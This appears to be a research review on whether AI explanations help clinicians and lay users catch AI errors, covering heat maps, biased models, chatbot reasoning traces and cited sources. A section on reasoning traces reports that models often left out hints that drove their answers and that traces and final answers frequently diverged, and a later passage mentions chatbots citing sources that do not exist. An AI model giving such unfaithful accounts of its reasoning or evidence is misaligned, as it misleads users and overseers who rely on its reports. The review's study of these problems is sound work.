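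| Negative | 5 | Harder tasks, a poor first impression of the AI, self-assessment, domain knowledge |
| No explicit effect | 6 | Similar examples, feature weights, showing the AI's uncertainty |

The positive group mostly contains methods that make people think or make checking easier, while the usual kinds of explanation are listed as having no effect. That agrees with the maze studies, but a simple count ignores how large each effect was and how many people took part. It also includes forcing functions as a success, even though they did not improve overall decisions about meals. Some of the negative entries, such as harder tasks, are conditions people face rather than remedies.

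Checking an AI's answer can be much harder in a hospital than in these experiments, and an error can do much more harm. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians had no time to examine explanations of individual predictions and instead asked for evidence that the tool had passed clinical validation.

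## Hospital clinicians advised by a deliberately biased model

Most of the participants in these experiments were online volunteers judging reviews, mazes or meals. Clinicians know far more about their work, so they might notice when an AI's explanation makes no medical sense. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make a model's logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it. In 2023 Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published a randomised experiment in the medical journal JAMA that tested whether clinicians would notice, using models the researchers had deliberately biased.

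### The experiment

The 457 participants were physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients in 13 US states. They read about patients with acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs cannot keep oxygen and carbon dioxide at safe levels. Each case gave the patient's symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray. For every patient, the clinicians separately assessed whether each of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a long-term lung disease) was a cause.

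Clinicians assessed the first two patients without AI, which gave the researchers a baseline. For the next six patients, they saw a model's rating of how likely each disease was. The ratings came from a standard model for three of these patients and from a biased one for the other three. A random half of the clinicians also saw a heat map, which coloured the parts of the X-ray that had most influenced the rating.

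One of the biased models gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. The researchers had trained it to predict age from X-rays and presented its output as a pneumonia rating. Its heat maps therefore highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, and left the lungs mostly uncoloured. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team considered these explanations obvious and expected clinicians to stop relying on the model after seeing them.

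The table gives the results. The accuracy figures for the four AI conditions come from adding each change to the baseline.

| Advice | Diagnostic accuracy | Change from baseline in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% (68.3 to 77.8) | |
| Standard model | 75.9% | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) |
| Standard model with heat map | 77.4% | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | 61.7% | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) |
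| Biased model with heat map | 63.9% | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With three assessments per patient, the biased model led to about one extra mistake for every three patients, while the standard model prevented about one for every eleven or twelve. At these rates, a hospital using the advice without heat maps would make more mistakes than it avoided if the model was biased in more than about a fifth of cases.

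The heat maps recovered 2.3 points of the loss, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2, so chance could explain the whole improvement. A modest benefit is still possible, but even a recovery of 7.2 points would leave more than a third of the loss. There was no sign that heat maps led clinicians to accept more bad advice, although explanations had that effect on lay volunteers in some experiments.

### Why the heat map did not protect clinicians

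To benefit from such a map, a clinician must notice that the colours lie outside the lungs, know that the colours mark what influenced the rating, and conclude that the rating is poor evidence of pneumonia. They must then disregard the rating, which they have already seen. Jabbour's own account, in the University of Michigan article, is that clinicians need to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to convey.

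Heat maps also show only where in an image the important information was, not what it was, as Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) point out in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*. A doctor who sees a coloured spine can't tell from it that the model is estimating age, and may assume that the map is imprecise.

Even a clinician who reads the map correctly still has to make the diagnosis, because the map can show that the AI's reason is bad without making its answer any easier to check. In the maze experiments, a path through a wall reliably meant that the AI's answer was wrong. A pneumonia rating based on age is bad evidence, but it may still be correct, since an 80-year-old with respiratory failure may well have pneumonia.

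The biased advice lowered clinicians' accuracy mainly by leading them to diagnose diseases that were absent, which reduced their specificity (the ability to rule out a disease in people who do not have it). A high rating may have prompted them to reinterpret ambiguous signs, such as a cough or a hazy patch on the X-ray, as support for the AI's diagnosis.

The experiment was a web survey, and its participants were younger than average, with a median age of 34. Specialists in medical imaging might have understood the maps better. Each participant saw only three biased cases, whereas someone who used the same model for months might notice that it kept finding pneumonia in the elderly.

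### Marked regions and example images

A 2024 study by Drew Prinster, Amama Mahmood and colleagues did include imaging specialists. In it, 132 radiologists and 88 physicians from internal or emergency medicine diagnosed eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI. The advice was correct for six X-rays and wrong for two.

Some of the physicians saw what researchers call a local explanation, in this case a box around the part of the patient's X-ray that led to the AI's diagnosis. The others saw a global explanation, in this case a typical X-ray of the suggested condition to compare with the patient's.

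| | Boxed region | Example image |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the advice was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Accuracy when the advice was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Time spent on right advice | 19.0 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
| Time spent on wrong advice | 19.6 seconds | 23.5 seconds |

Boxes clearly led to better diagnoses than example images when the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, example images did slightly better, but that difference could be due to chance, and the study had too few such cases to tell.

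The researchers also measured how quickly physicians aligned their diagnosis with the AI's, which they call "simple trust". Boxes increased it by about the same amount whether the advice was right or wrong. But the type of explanation did not clearly affect how useful physicians found the advice or how confident they felt, so they were probably unaware of its effect on them.

One X-ray showed a rib fracture, which is easy to miss. When the AI's advice was correct, 64% of physicians with a box diagnosed the fracture, compared with 46% of those with an example image. A box shows the doctor where to look, which an image of another patient's fracture cannot do. Another X-ray showed a hiatus hernia, in which part of the stomach pushes up into the chest. When the AI wrongly called this X-ray normal, only about a fifth of physicians found the hernia, whichever explanation they had.

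The benefit of boxes over example images also depended on expertise. With correct advice, radiologists saw this benefit only when the AI reported low confidence, and the other physicians only when it reported high confidence. The researchers suggest that non-specialists are easily swayed by a precise box when the AI reports high confidence, while radiologists are especially sceptical when it reports low confidence and shows only a similar image.

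Participants in the study always saw advice with an explanation, so it cannot show whether either explanation was better than none. An earlier experiment by Susanne Gaube and colleagues, with 223 physicians, compared advice with and without explanatory marks on the X-ray. The marks improved the diagnoses of internal medicine and emergency physicians but had no clear benefit for radiologists.

### Clinicians' trust

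*How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke, 2024) systematically reviews ten studies, including Gaube and colleagues' experiment. Explanations increased clinicians' trust in five of the studies and had no significant effect in three. In the other two, explanations could raise or lower trust, depending on how clear and coherent they were.

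These studies are weak evidence that explanations build trust among clinicians. All had at least a moderate risk of bias, one had only two physicians, and another did not report how many clinicians took part. In the largest, which included 295 physicians in Taiwan, those who found AI's results explainable were more inclined to trust it, but a favourable view of AI could produce both opinions.

Two studies in the review, both by Mohammad Naiseh and colleagues, looked at how clinicians use explanations of advice on cancer treatment. Some clinicians skipped the explanations because they were long, repetitive or irrelevant to the patient. Others misread them, or consulted them only to confirm what they already thought. In the larger study, with 41 practitioners, explanations made people more inclined to accept recommendations but did not help them identify incorrect ones.

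*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a broader review from 2026, reports somewhat more encouraging results. Explanations often raised clinicians' trust in very accurate systems and lowered it in error-prone ones, so their trust better matched each system's overall accuracy. But clinicians often could not tell a correct recommendation from an incorrect one, and explanations sometimes made them accept more of the incorrect ones.

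### Validation or explanation

Before Jabbour's experiment, Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued against relying on explanations at the bedside in a 2021 article in The Lancet Digital Health. They called instead for rigorous internal and external validation, which they described as "a more direct means of achieving the goals often associated with explainability". Internal validation tests a model on new cases from the places that supplied its training data, and external validation tests it on cases from elsewhere.

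They accept that explanations can help experts study how a model behaves in general, but they object to explanations of single predictions, because a doctor usually can't tell whether such an explanation is sound and must rely on intuition. In a 2020 talk reported in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, Ghassemi added that people trust AI too much when they think it can do something they can't, or when they expect it to reduce risk. Both beliefs are common in emergency and intensive care. She also described research in which medical experts rated advice as less reliable if they believed it came from an AI but were just as influenced by it, so a doctor's scepticism may offer patients little protection.

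Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, reply that developers don't have to choose between validating a model thoroughly and explaining it. They also doubt that validation is enough. Clinical trials are slow and expensive, their patients often differ from those in ordinary practice, and their results can go out of date. An explanation might reveal that a model is medically implausible before anyone spends money on a trial.

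Cinà and colleagues dispute the comparison with drugs like paracetamol. They point out that hospitals let only trained specialists operate radiography machines, because operators need some understanding of how the machines can fail. AI can also fail in ways that drugs do not, for example when a hospital changes how it records data. Doctors do misread explanations, but scientists also misread statistical tests, and the usual remedy for that is better training.

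Cinà and colleagues concede that explanations of images are hard to interpret, since a coloured patch does not show what the model detected there. They expect more from explanations of medical records, where each item has a clear meaning. If an explanation gives a patient's weight and blood sugar as the main reasons for a prediction, a doctor can judge whether that is sensible. This is plausible, but the recruiters and other participants who rated job applicants stayed closer to the wrong scores even though they could understand every item in their charts.

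The strongest examples in favour of explanations are of experts examining a model before doctors use it. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model that predicted deaths in intensive care partly from visits by a priest. Such a model could do well in validation at the hospital where it was trained, then fail when visiting customs changed or another hospital adopted it. An explanation of the model's general behaviour immediately reveals that it relies on these visits.

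The heat maps from Jabbour's biased models did not protect a clinician diagnosing one patient, but an auditor who looked through a hundred of the maps would have seen bones highlighted repeatedly. The auditor could also have found the fault by comparing the model's accuracy in older and younger patients, but only if they had thought to check age. On the present evidence, Ghassemi and colleagues are right that heat maps are a poor safeguard for individual patients, and Cinà and colleagues are right that explanations can reveal faults that a validation study was not designed to detect.

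### Model fact sheets

Auditors who find a fault in a model need a way to tell clinicians about it. One way is a model fact sheet, a short summary of what the model is for, which patients its training data came from, how accurate it is and when not to use it. Two well-known formats are Model Cards and Model Facts. Ghassemi wants doctors to have something similar, a warning of when a model is likely to be wrong.

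A sheet for the age-based model might include a warning that the model diagnoses pneumonia far too often in patients over 80. A doctor could apply that warning by checking the patient's age, which is much easier than interpreting a heat map. The warning would also give doctors the kind of pattern that Jacovi and colleagues consider necessary for trusting a model's answers. However, doctors could not tell from the sheet which patients over 80 the model was wrong about, and the sheet could not include a fault that nobody had found.

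There is little evidence that fact sheets work. Researchers have interviewed clinicians and AI experts about what the sheets should contain, but there appears to be no randomised trial testing whether clinicians who read one make better decisions. Doctors who skip a long explanation may also skip a fact sheet.

### Newer experiments

The results of recent experiments on medical images mostly match Jabbour's. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes one in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw an AI's predictions, and to 88.5% when heat maps were added, but the further gain was not statistically significant. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) describes a Nature Medicine study of primary care physicians and laypeople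 in which explanations sometimes did more harm than good.

Nicolson and colleagues asked nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar to estimate the age of fetuses from ultrasound images. Their average error was 23.5 days when they worked alone and 15.7 days when they saw the AI's estimates. Adding explanations, which compared parts of the image with images from the training data, reduced the error to 14.3 days, but chance could explain the further improvement. Agreement with the statement "I trust the algorithm" went from 3.3 to 3.0 out of 5, a change that chance could also explain.

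Participants varied widely around these averages, some doing better with explanations and others worse. Age, experience and prior opinions of AI did not predict who would benefit. Those who said afterwards that the explanations had helped tended to be the ones who improved. With only ten participants this is tentative, but it suggests that a hospital could let clinicians turn explanations off.

Showing the AI's uncertainty also has drawbacks. In *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, a 2025 trial, pharmacists checked whether prescriptions contained the right medication. Those who saw the AI's uncertainty more often rejected correctly filled prescriptions that the AI had advised them to accept. Those who saw only its verdict tended to rely too much on the AI when it made certain errors.

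*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports the most favourable result. In this trial, 101 American radiologists were given 20 cases ranging from easy to hard, with either no AI or advice from GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. Radiologists who saw a step-by-step argument for the model's diagnosis scored 12.2 percentage points higher than those without AI (95% interval 5.3 to 19.2) and 7.2 points higher than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation (0.3 to 14.2). A list of five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification, brought no clear benefit over working without AI.

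Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors recognise the model's errors, but their figures only partly support this. Radiologists followed 30% of wrong diagnoses that came with a step-by-step argument, compared with 63 to 80% of wrong top suggestions when they saw the list. But they followed only 25 to 31% of wrong diagnoses that came with little or no explanation, so adding the argument did not make errors easier to catch.

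Part of the gain may come from better advice, since the model was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it wrote out its reasoning and in 15 when it did not. The step-by-step group was still ahead after a statistical adjustment for this difference. The advantage was no longer significant when the researchers looked only at cases where all versions of the advice were equally right or wrong, although this also removed cases where the advice could have made the most difference. The radiologists also seem to have paid little attention to whether the reasoning was sound. They followed 91% of correct diagnoses when the reasoning was correct and 94% when it contained errors.

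## Chatbots that explain their own answers

A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, writes an explanation the same way it writes an answer, by generating text one small piece at a time. GPT-4 produced its arguments for the radiologists this way, whereas a heat map comes from a separate method. The model's explanation is fluent, uses the vocabulary of the subject and usually comes without the user asking for it, but it does not necessarily reflect how the model reached the answer.

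*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) suggests that chatbots explain so much because companies train them partly on people's choices between responses, and people tend to prefer long, detailed ones. Chatbots may therefore give explanations because users like them, which doesn't show that the explanations help users notice mistakes.

Chatbot users see three main kinds of explanation. Reasoning models write a long reasoning trace before their final answer. Some models, such as those of the Chinese company DeepSeek, show the full trace, while OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show what seems to be a summary. The third kind is an explanation that a model can write after its answer, to justify it.

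### Reasons that the model leaves out

To test whether a trace reflects what drove an answer, researchers ask a model a question, then ask it again with a hint added, such as "the answer is C." If the model switches to C, the hint evidently made the difference, and an accurate account of the reasoning would mention it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) reports that two reasoning models from early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, acknowledged the hint only about 25% and 39% of the time. It also cites other researchers' warning that such tests can overstate the problem. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports that reasoning models do better on such tests than other language models but are still far from perfect.

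Traces can omit important reasons even when no one has planted a hint. In one example from *Would this change your answer?* (2026), a model planned an alternative history involving President Wilson. In 27 of 30 attempts, the trace contained nothing about how the model would portray him. In the other three, it described him as neutral, although the user's request stated the opposite.

The final answer can also differ from the trace before it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint had influenced one of 12 openly available models. The trace and the visible answer differed in 55.4% of them, ranging from 19.6% to 94.7% across models. A user who sees only the answer may miss a warning sign in the trace.

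These omissions matter less when readers can check the steps themselves, as in the mazes, than when they can only judge how convincing the steps sound.

### Exam answers that people could not check

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, studied readers in that position. They recruited high-school graduates online and showed them mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. The participants had studied these subjects, so they could partly follow an explanation, but few could solve the problems. Each person saw eight answers from DeepSeek-R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each answer they judged correctly.

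The researchers assigned about 25 people to each of five groups. One group saw only the answers. Another also saw DeepSeek-R1's full reasoning trace, and a third saw a different model's summary of the trace. The fourth group saw a one-sided case for each answer, and the fifth saw arguments for and against it. A model that had not produced the answers wrote the material for these last two groups.

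A calculus problem shows how different these texts were. The trace was long, and the model stopped several times to recheck a step. The one-sided case was a tidy derivation. The answer was correct, so the arguments against it identified no actual mistake and consisted mostly of slips that somebody could make, such as mishandling a substitution or forgetting to halve a result.

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap in points | Correct judgements | False trust |
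|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 | 53.1% | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 | 60.5% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 | 57.5% | 43.6% |
| One-sided case | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 | 60.4% | 40.9% |

"False trust," the paper's own measure, is the share of accepted answers that were wrong. The paper gives two slightly different sets of accuracy figures, and the table uses the set that matches the acceptance rates.

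Accepting more answers was enough to raise Anna's accuracy, but it would not be enough here because half the answers were wrong. A score reliably above 50% therefore reflects some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, and in every group that ability was modest.

### What the figures support

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative", and that only arguments for and against an answer help people tell right answers from wrong ones. They also report that traces and one-sided explanations significantly increased false trust compared with showing the answer alone. But in their own table, false trust was highest in the group that saw no explanation.

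The researchers attribute that high figure to participants' limited knowledge, which left them unable to judge an answer without an explanation. This is plausible, but it implies that the explanations gave people some basis for judging. People who saw a trace accepted many more right answers than those who saw only the answer, and no more wrong ones. Their overall accuracy matched that of people who saw arguments for and against. "Persuasive but not informative" fits the one-sided case better, because that group accepted the most wrong answers, although it also accepted more right answers than the group with no explanation.

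The statistical tests give little support to a ranking of the five displays. The main analysis, which allows for differences between people and between questions, compares the display of arguments for and against with each of the other four on three measures of judgement. Two of the twelve tests were significant. People who saw both sides judged more answers correctly than people who saw only the answer (p = 0.032), and they accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw a one-sided case (p = 0.017). Neither result would remain significant after a standard correction for running twelve tests, which requires a p-value below about 0.004.

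Simpler comparisons in the same appendix are even less favourable. The estimated accuracy gain from seeing both sides rather than only the answer is 7.3 percentage points, with an interval from −2.6 to 17.0. The paper's main warning depends on comparing traces with the answer alone, but none of the reported tests does this.

The study was also small for its purpose. Each group judged about 100 wrong answers, so in a simple comparison two groups would have to differ by about 14 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation, and the largest difference in the table is 11. The best-supported conclusion is that people probably accept fewer errors when they see a case for both sides than when they see a case for one side. It remains unclear whether a trace is better or worse than no explanation.

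The best display would also depend on how accurate the model is. Suppose people accepted right and wrong answers at the rates in the table, but the model was right nine times in ten. Those who saw a trace would judge 72% of answers correctly and those who saw both sides 66%, because rejecting right answers would now be the more common mistake. People who accepted every answer would judge 90% correctly.

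### How helpful the explanations felt

After judging each answer, participants said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached it. They said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided explanations but only 56.5% of the traces, which showed the working-out that preceded the answer. The one-sided explanations came from a model that had played no part in producing the answers.

People accepted 87% of the answers whose traces they found helpful and 36% of the others. The paper's figures imply that about 55% of the answers with helpful traces were right, compared with 44% of the others, so a helpful trace was only a weak sign of a right answer. People were asked about helpfulness last, so they may have called a trace helpful because they had already decided the answer was right.

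### Finding a faulty step

People may do better when they can follow each step. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* by Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), 50 people recruited mainly through university classes looked for errors in reasoning that OpenAI's GPT-5 had written. The problems involved short arithmetic, factual questions and logic puzzles, and the reasoning averaged fewer than four steps. The researchers presented the reasoning in six formats and planted one error in some examples, such as a miscalculation or a false premise.

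| Format | Chosen as favourite | False alarms on correct reasoning | Planted errors located |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| Step-by-step reasoning with a vote among several attempts | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |
| A plan, then its execution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| A series of smaller problems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| A general template, then its application | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |

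Participants did best at finding errors in plain step-by-step reasoning, on both measures. Their favourite format, a plan followed by its execution, was among the worst. Participants most often said that errors were easiest to locate in the series of smaller problems. They did locate most errors in it, but they also raised the most false alarms.

Each person searched each format for errors only once, so a few answers could account for some of these differences. The two step-by-step formats also had very different results despite presenting similar text, which is another reason for caution. It is safer to conclude that a format's popularity is a poor guide to how well people can find errors in it.

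These results are much better than the exam study's, but the tasks were very different. Lim and colleagues asked people to find one faulty step in a short piece of reasoning about an easy problem. In the exam study, DeepSeek-R1's traces were long, and the participants could not have solved most of the problems themselves.

### Sources and contradictions

Readers who cannot check a chatbot's reasoning may still be able to check its sources. Kim and colleagues tested this with 308 people and 12 trivia questions, such as whether lungs or skin contain a higher percentage of water. They chose questions that fewer than half the people in a pilot had answered correctly. Each participant answered eight, with help from what they believed was a chatbot called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Each answer came with a one-paragraph explanation, three links to sources, both, or neither.

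| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

The last column averages the paper's figures for right and wrong answers. When answers came without an explanation or sources, people accepted more wrong answers than right ones, because the right answers were surprising and the wrong ones sounded more plausible.

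Explanations made people more willing to accept both right and wrong answers. They also made people much less inclined to ask follow-up questions, which give users an easy chance to discover mistakes. Participants said they would probably ask one after 65% of wrong answers that came without an explanation or sources, but after 28% of those that came with an explanation. The drop was similar for right answers.

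Sources had a more useful effect, increasing acceptance of right answers and reducing acceptance of wrong ones. But participants clicked a link in only about a quarter of the cases that offered any, and 189 of the 308 participants never clicked one. If the links helped only the people who opened them, acceptance of wrong answers must have dropped by about 36 points among those people to produce the overall 10-point drop.

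Some participants wrote that the mere presence of links made an answer more credible, and this effect would apply to wrong answers too. Kim and colleagues found that the links in the experiment were all real and relevant and tended to be accurate. Users can't count on this, because chatbots sometimes cite sources that do not exist or do not support the answer.

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave Brazil's population as about 213 million out of 430 million, which is roughly half. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones.

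That is a real difference, but most people still accepted an answer that its own explanation contradicted. The contradictions arose by chance in three questions, so something else about those questions may have made people suspicious.

### Longer answers

A longer explanation can by itself make people more confident in a chatbot's answer. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to estimate the chance that a chatbot's answer was right. The answers came from three older models, including GPT-3.5. In one part of the study, the shortest explanations gave only the answer and how sure the model was, while the longest were paragraphs of around 100 words. People were more confident in answers with longer explanations.

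The researchers measured how well people's confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones using the AUC, the probability that a person rates a randomly chosen right answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Long explanations made people more confident, but the average AUC was 0.54 with them and 0.57 with no explanation, and the evidence favoured no real difference.

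The probabilities that the models assigned to possible answers were a better guide to whether they were right than their explanations were. These probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of about 0.75 to 0.78. The models' ordinary explanations sounded much the same whether or not the answers were likely to be right, and people who read them reached an AUC of only about 0.59 to 0.60.

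One remedy is to match the chatbot's wording to the model's confidence. People responded sensibly to phrases such as "I am not sure" and "I am somewhat sure". When Steyvers and colleagues analysed only the cases where the wording matched the model's confidence, people's estimates of accuracy were better calibrated, and they were better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

But their final answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. As in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, few people had a better answer than the model's. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answers they rejected were right 39% of the time.

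### Evidence on the same screen

Few people in the trivia experiment opened the links, perhaps because doing so meant leaving the page. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026) put the evidence one click away on the same screen. Their 208 participants, online workers with no fact-checking training, saw an AI's verdict on whether a claim was true, the AI's certainty and two short documents it had used. They could accept the verdict or do more research.

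Almost all participants looked at the evidence, and 64% opened both documents for every claim. Participants accepted 73% of the AI's correct verdicts and 36% of its incorrect ones, a gap of 38 points. This gap is far wider than in the exam or trivia studies, although the tasks are too different to attribute all of the difference to where the evidence was placed.

Written explanations did not clearly change how often people accepted right or wrong verdicts, but people who had one were less likely to open all the documents. Without an explanation, 83% of participants opened them all, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that had one. People seem to have used the explanation in place of some of the reading. That did no measurable harm here, but the researchers had edited the explanations for consistency, and a less careful explanation might hide a problem that the documents would reveal.

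People who trusted the AI more reported using the evidence less (r = −0.29), so they were probably less likely to find its mistakes. Trust accounts for only about 8% of the variation in evidence use, and it is unclear which affects the other. People who trust the AI may feel less need to check its answers, or people who check may find mistakes and lose trust.

Showing people the evidence behind an answer can also lower their trust without changing what they do. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that linked each claim in a chatbot's answer about research papers to the passages supporting it. The 26 participants reported less trust in the chatbot with this interface than with an ordinary one, but relied on it about as much.

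### Agreement that proves nothing

A chatbot's explanation can seem to support its answer independently when it only repeats the same judgement. In the used-car experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, GPT-5.1 judged from photographs and specifications whether each car's asking price was reasonable, and was right for 75% of the cars. Written explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2 to 4 points but did not help people override wrong advice. The experiment also tested showing people two separate verdicts, one based on the photographs alone and the other on the specifications alone.

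The researchers chose the cars so that agreement between these two verdicts did not indicate whether the overall advice was right, but participants still treated it as confirmation. Showing the separate verdicts raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.8% to 74.7%, but cut the share of wrong advice that people overrode from 41.9% to 35.8%. When the two verdicts conflicted, showing them made no clear difference to people's decisions, although a conflict is the more natural reason to look again.

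People who saw both the explanations and the separate verdicts were right 66.9% of the time, compared with 61.8% for people who saw neither. They also accepted more of the advice, 74.1% compared with 64.9%. By Schoeffer and colleagues' formula, when an AI is right 75% of the time, each extra percentage point of acceptance adds half a point of accuracy, so the extra acceptance alone accounts for about 4.6 of the 5.1 points gained. Every group scored below the 75% it would have reached by accepting all the advice.

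### Explanations that point to a clue

The most encouraging result comes from two quiz tournaments in *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026), where 23 experienced quiz players formed teams with 16 AI systems. In one part of the game, a team first agreed on its own answer, then saw answers from two AI systems, each with a confidence score and an explanation, and made a final choice.

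One question was which element lies midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. The answer is nitrogen, since boron is element 5, nitrogen is 7 and fluorine is 9. A system called RodeRunner used the right method but got the arithmetic wrong, and answered carbon with 93% confidence. The other system answered nitrogen with 87% confidence and a clear explanation. The team had already chosen nitrogen and kept it. The arithmetic is easy to check, but the wrong answer had the higher confidence score.

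Teams were right 42.8% of the time at first and 81.7% after seeing the AI answers. Always choosing the better of the two AI answers would have given 77.6%, so teams got some questions right when both AI answers were wrong. Players were 12% more likely to abandon a wrong answer when the explanation cited specific clues from the question. However, Gor and colleagues did not assign the explanations at random, and a system that cites the right clue may also be more likely to have the right answer, so citing clues may have had less effect than the 12% suggests.

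The researchers also compared which features of explanations predicted correct answers and which predicted players' choices. Coherent reasoning and signs that the AI had understood the question were among the best predictors of a correct answer. Players were drawn more to quotations and to wording that resembled the question. Use of evidence from the question was the only feature that ranked near the top for both.

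Even so, teams seldom cited explanations as their reason for changing their minds. An observer who coded recordings of the games attributed 4.4% of these decisions to explanations and 54.8% to agreement between the AI systems. Agreement was usually a good guide, but it could mislead. When one system repeated a team's wrong answer and the other gave the right one, the team failed to adopt the right answer 64.5% of the time.

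The players knew nothing about the systems at the start and had to learn from the games which ones to believe. When the two systems disagreed, the rate at which players picked the right one rose from 27.1% to 75.0% over the rounds.

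## Judging a language model by trying it out

The quiz players learned which AI systems to believe by watching them answer many questions of the same kind. Most people who try a chatbot have much less evidence. They ask it a few things, then decide whether to give it other work that may be quite different. Siau and Wang list the chance to try a system among the factors that build trust, and a trial provides direct evidence of performance.

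A short trial can mislead through luck. A chatbot that is wrong one time in ten will get ten questions in a row right about 35% of the time. Even a long trial covers only the kinds of question the user thought to ask. Someone who has tested a chatbot on recipes and now has a question about tax must guess whether its performance on recipes predicts its performance on tax.

### The questions people hand over

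Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call this kind of guess the human generalization function. It takes a question, a model's answer to it, and a second question, and returns how likely a person would then think the model is to get the second question right. Someone who sees a chatbot solve a college physics problem may expect it to manage elementary mathematics, but may not change their view of its knowledge of Japanese literature.

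These guesses matter because people decide what to use a language model for. An ordinary test measures performance on a fixed set of questions, while users experience performance on the questions they hand over:

performance on a fixed set = sum of p(x) × t(x) over all questions x

performance in use = sum of h(x) × t(x) over all questions x

Here t(x) is 1 if the model gets question x right and 0 if not, p(x) is the question's share of the test, and h(x) is its share of the work people give to this particular model. A more capable model gets more questions right, but it may also lead people to hand over questions it can't answer.

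Vafa and colleagues give the example of two models that can both do arithmetic. Model A can do nothing else. Model B can also do multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which students learn first. Suppose a user has 100 arithmetic questions and 50 of each kind of calculus. After a short trial, the user correctly concludes that A can only do arithmetic, but sees B solve a multivariable problem and wrongly concludes that it can answer all three kinds of question.

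| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Single-variable calculus | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Multivariable calculus | 0 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Score on a fixed test of all 200 | 50% | 75% |
| Questions the user hands over | 100 | 200 |
| Share of those answered correctly | 100% | 75% |

B correctly answers every question that A does, and 50 more, but a quarter of its answers are wrong. If each right answer earns one point and each wrong answer loses c points, A scores 100 and B scores 150 − 50c. B is therefore better for the user only if a wrong answer does less harm than a right answer does good.

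Vafa and colleagues prove that such a reversal is always possible when one model correctly answers every question that another answers correctly, provided that neither gets everything right or everything wrong. The more capable model can never score lower on a fixed test, but there is always some way of choosing questions that makes it do worse in use. The proof does not show that people choose questions that way, so the researchers also collected data on how people generalize.

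### Learning from a single answer

In the survey, online participants estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question, and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two collections that researchers use to test language models, covering subjects from law to logic puzzles. The survey collected 18,972 of these judgments.

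For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to find pairs that would change people's estimates, and used more of those. BERT eventually predicted these changes fairly well, with an AUC of 0.81, where 0.5 is guessing. Predictions based only on whether the first answer was right had an AUC of 0.60. People's generalizations are therefore fairly regular, and a developer could in principle anticipate them.

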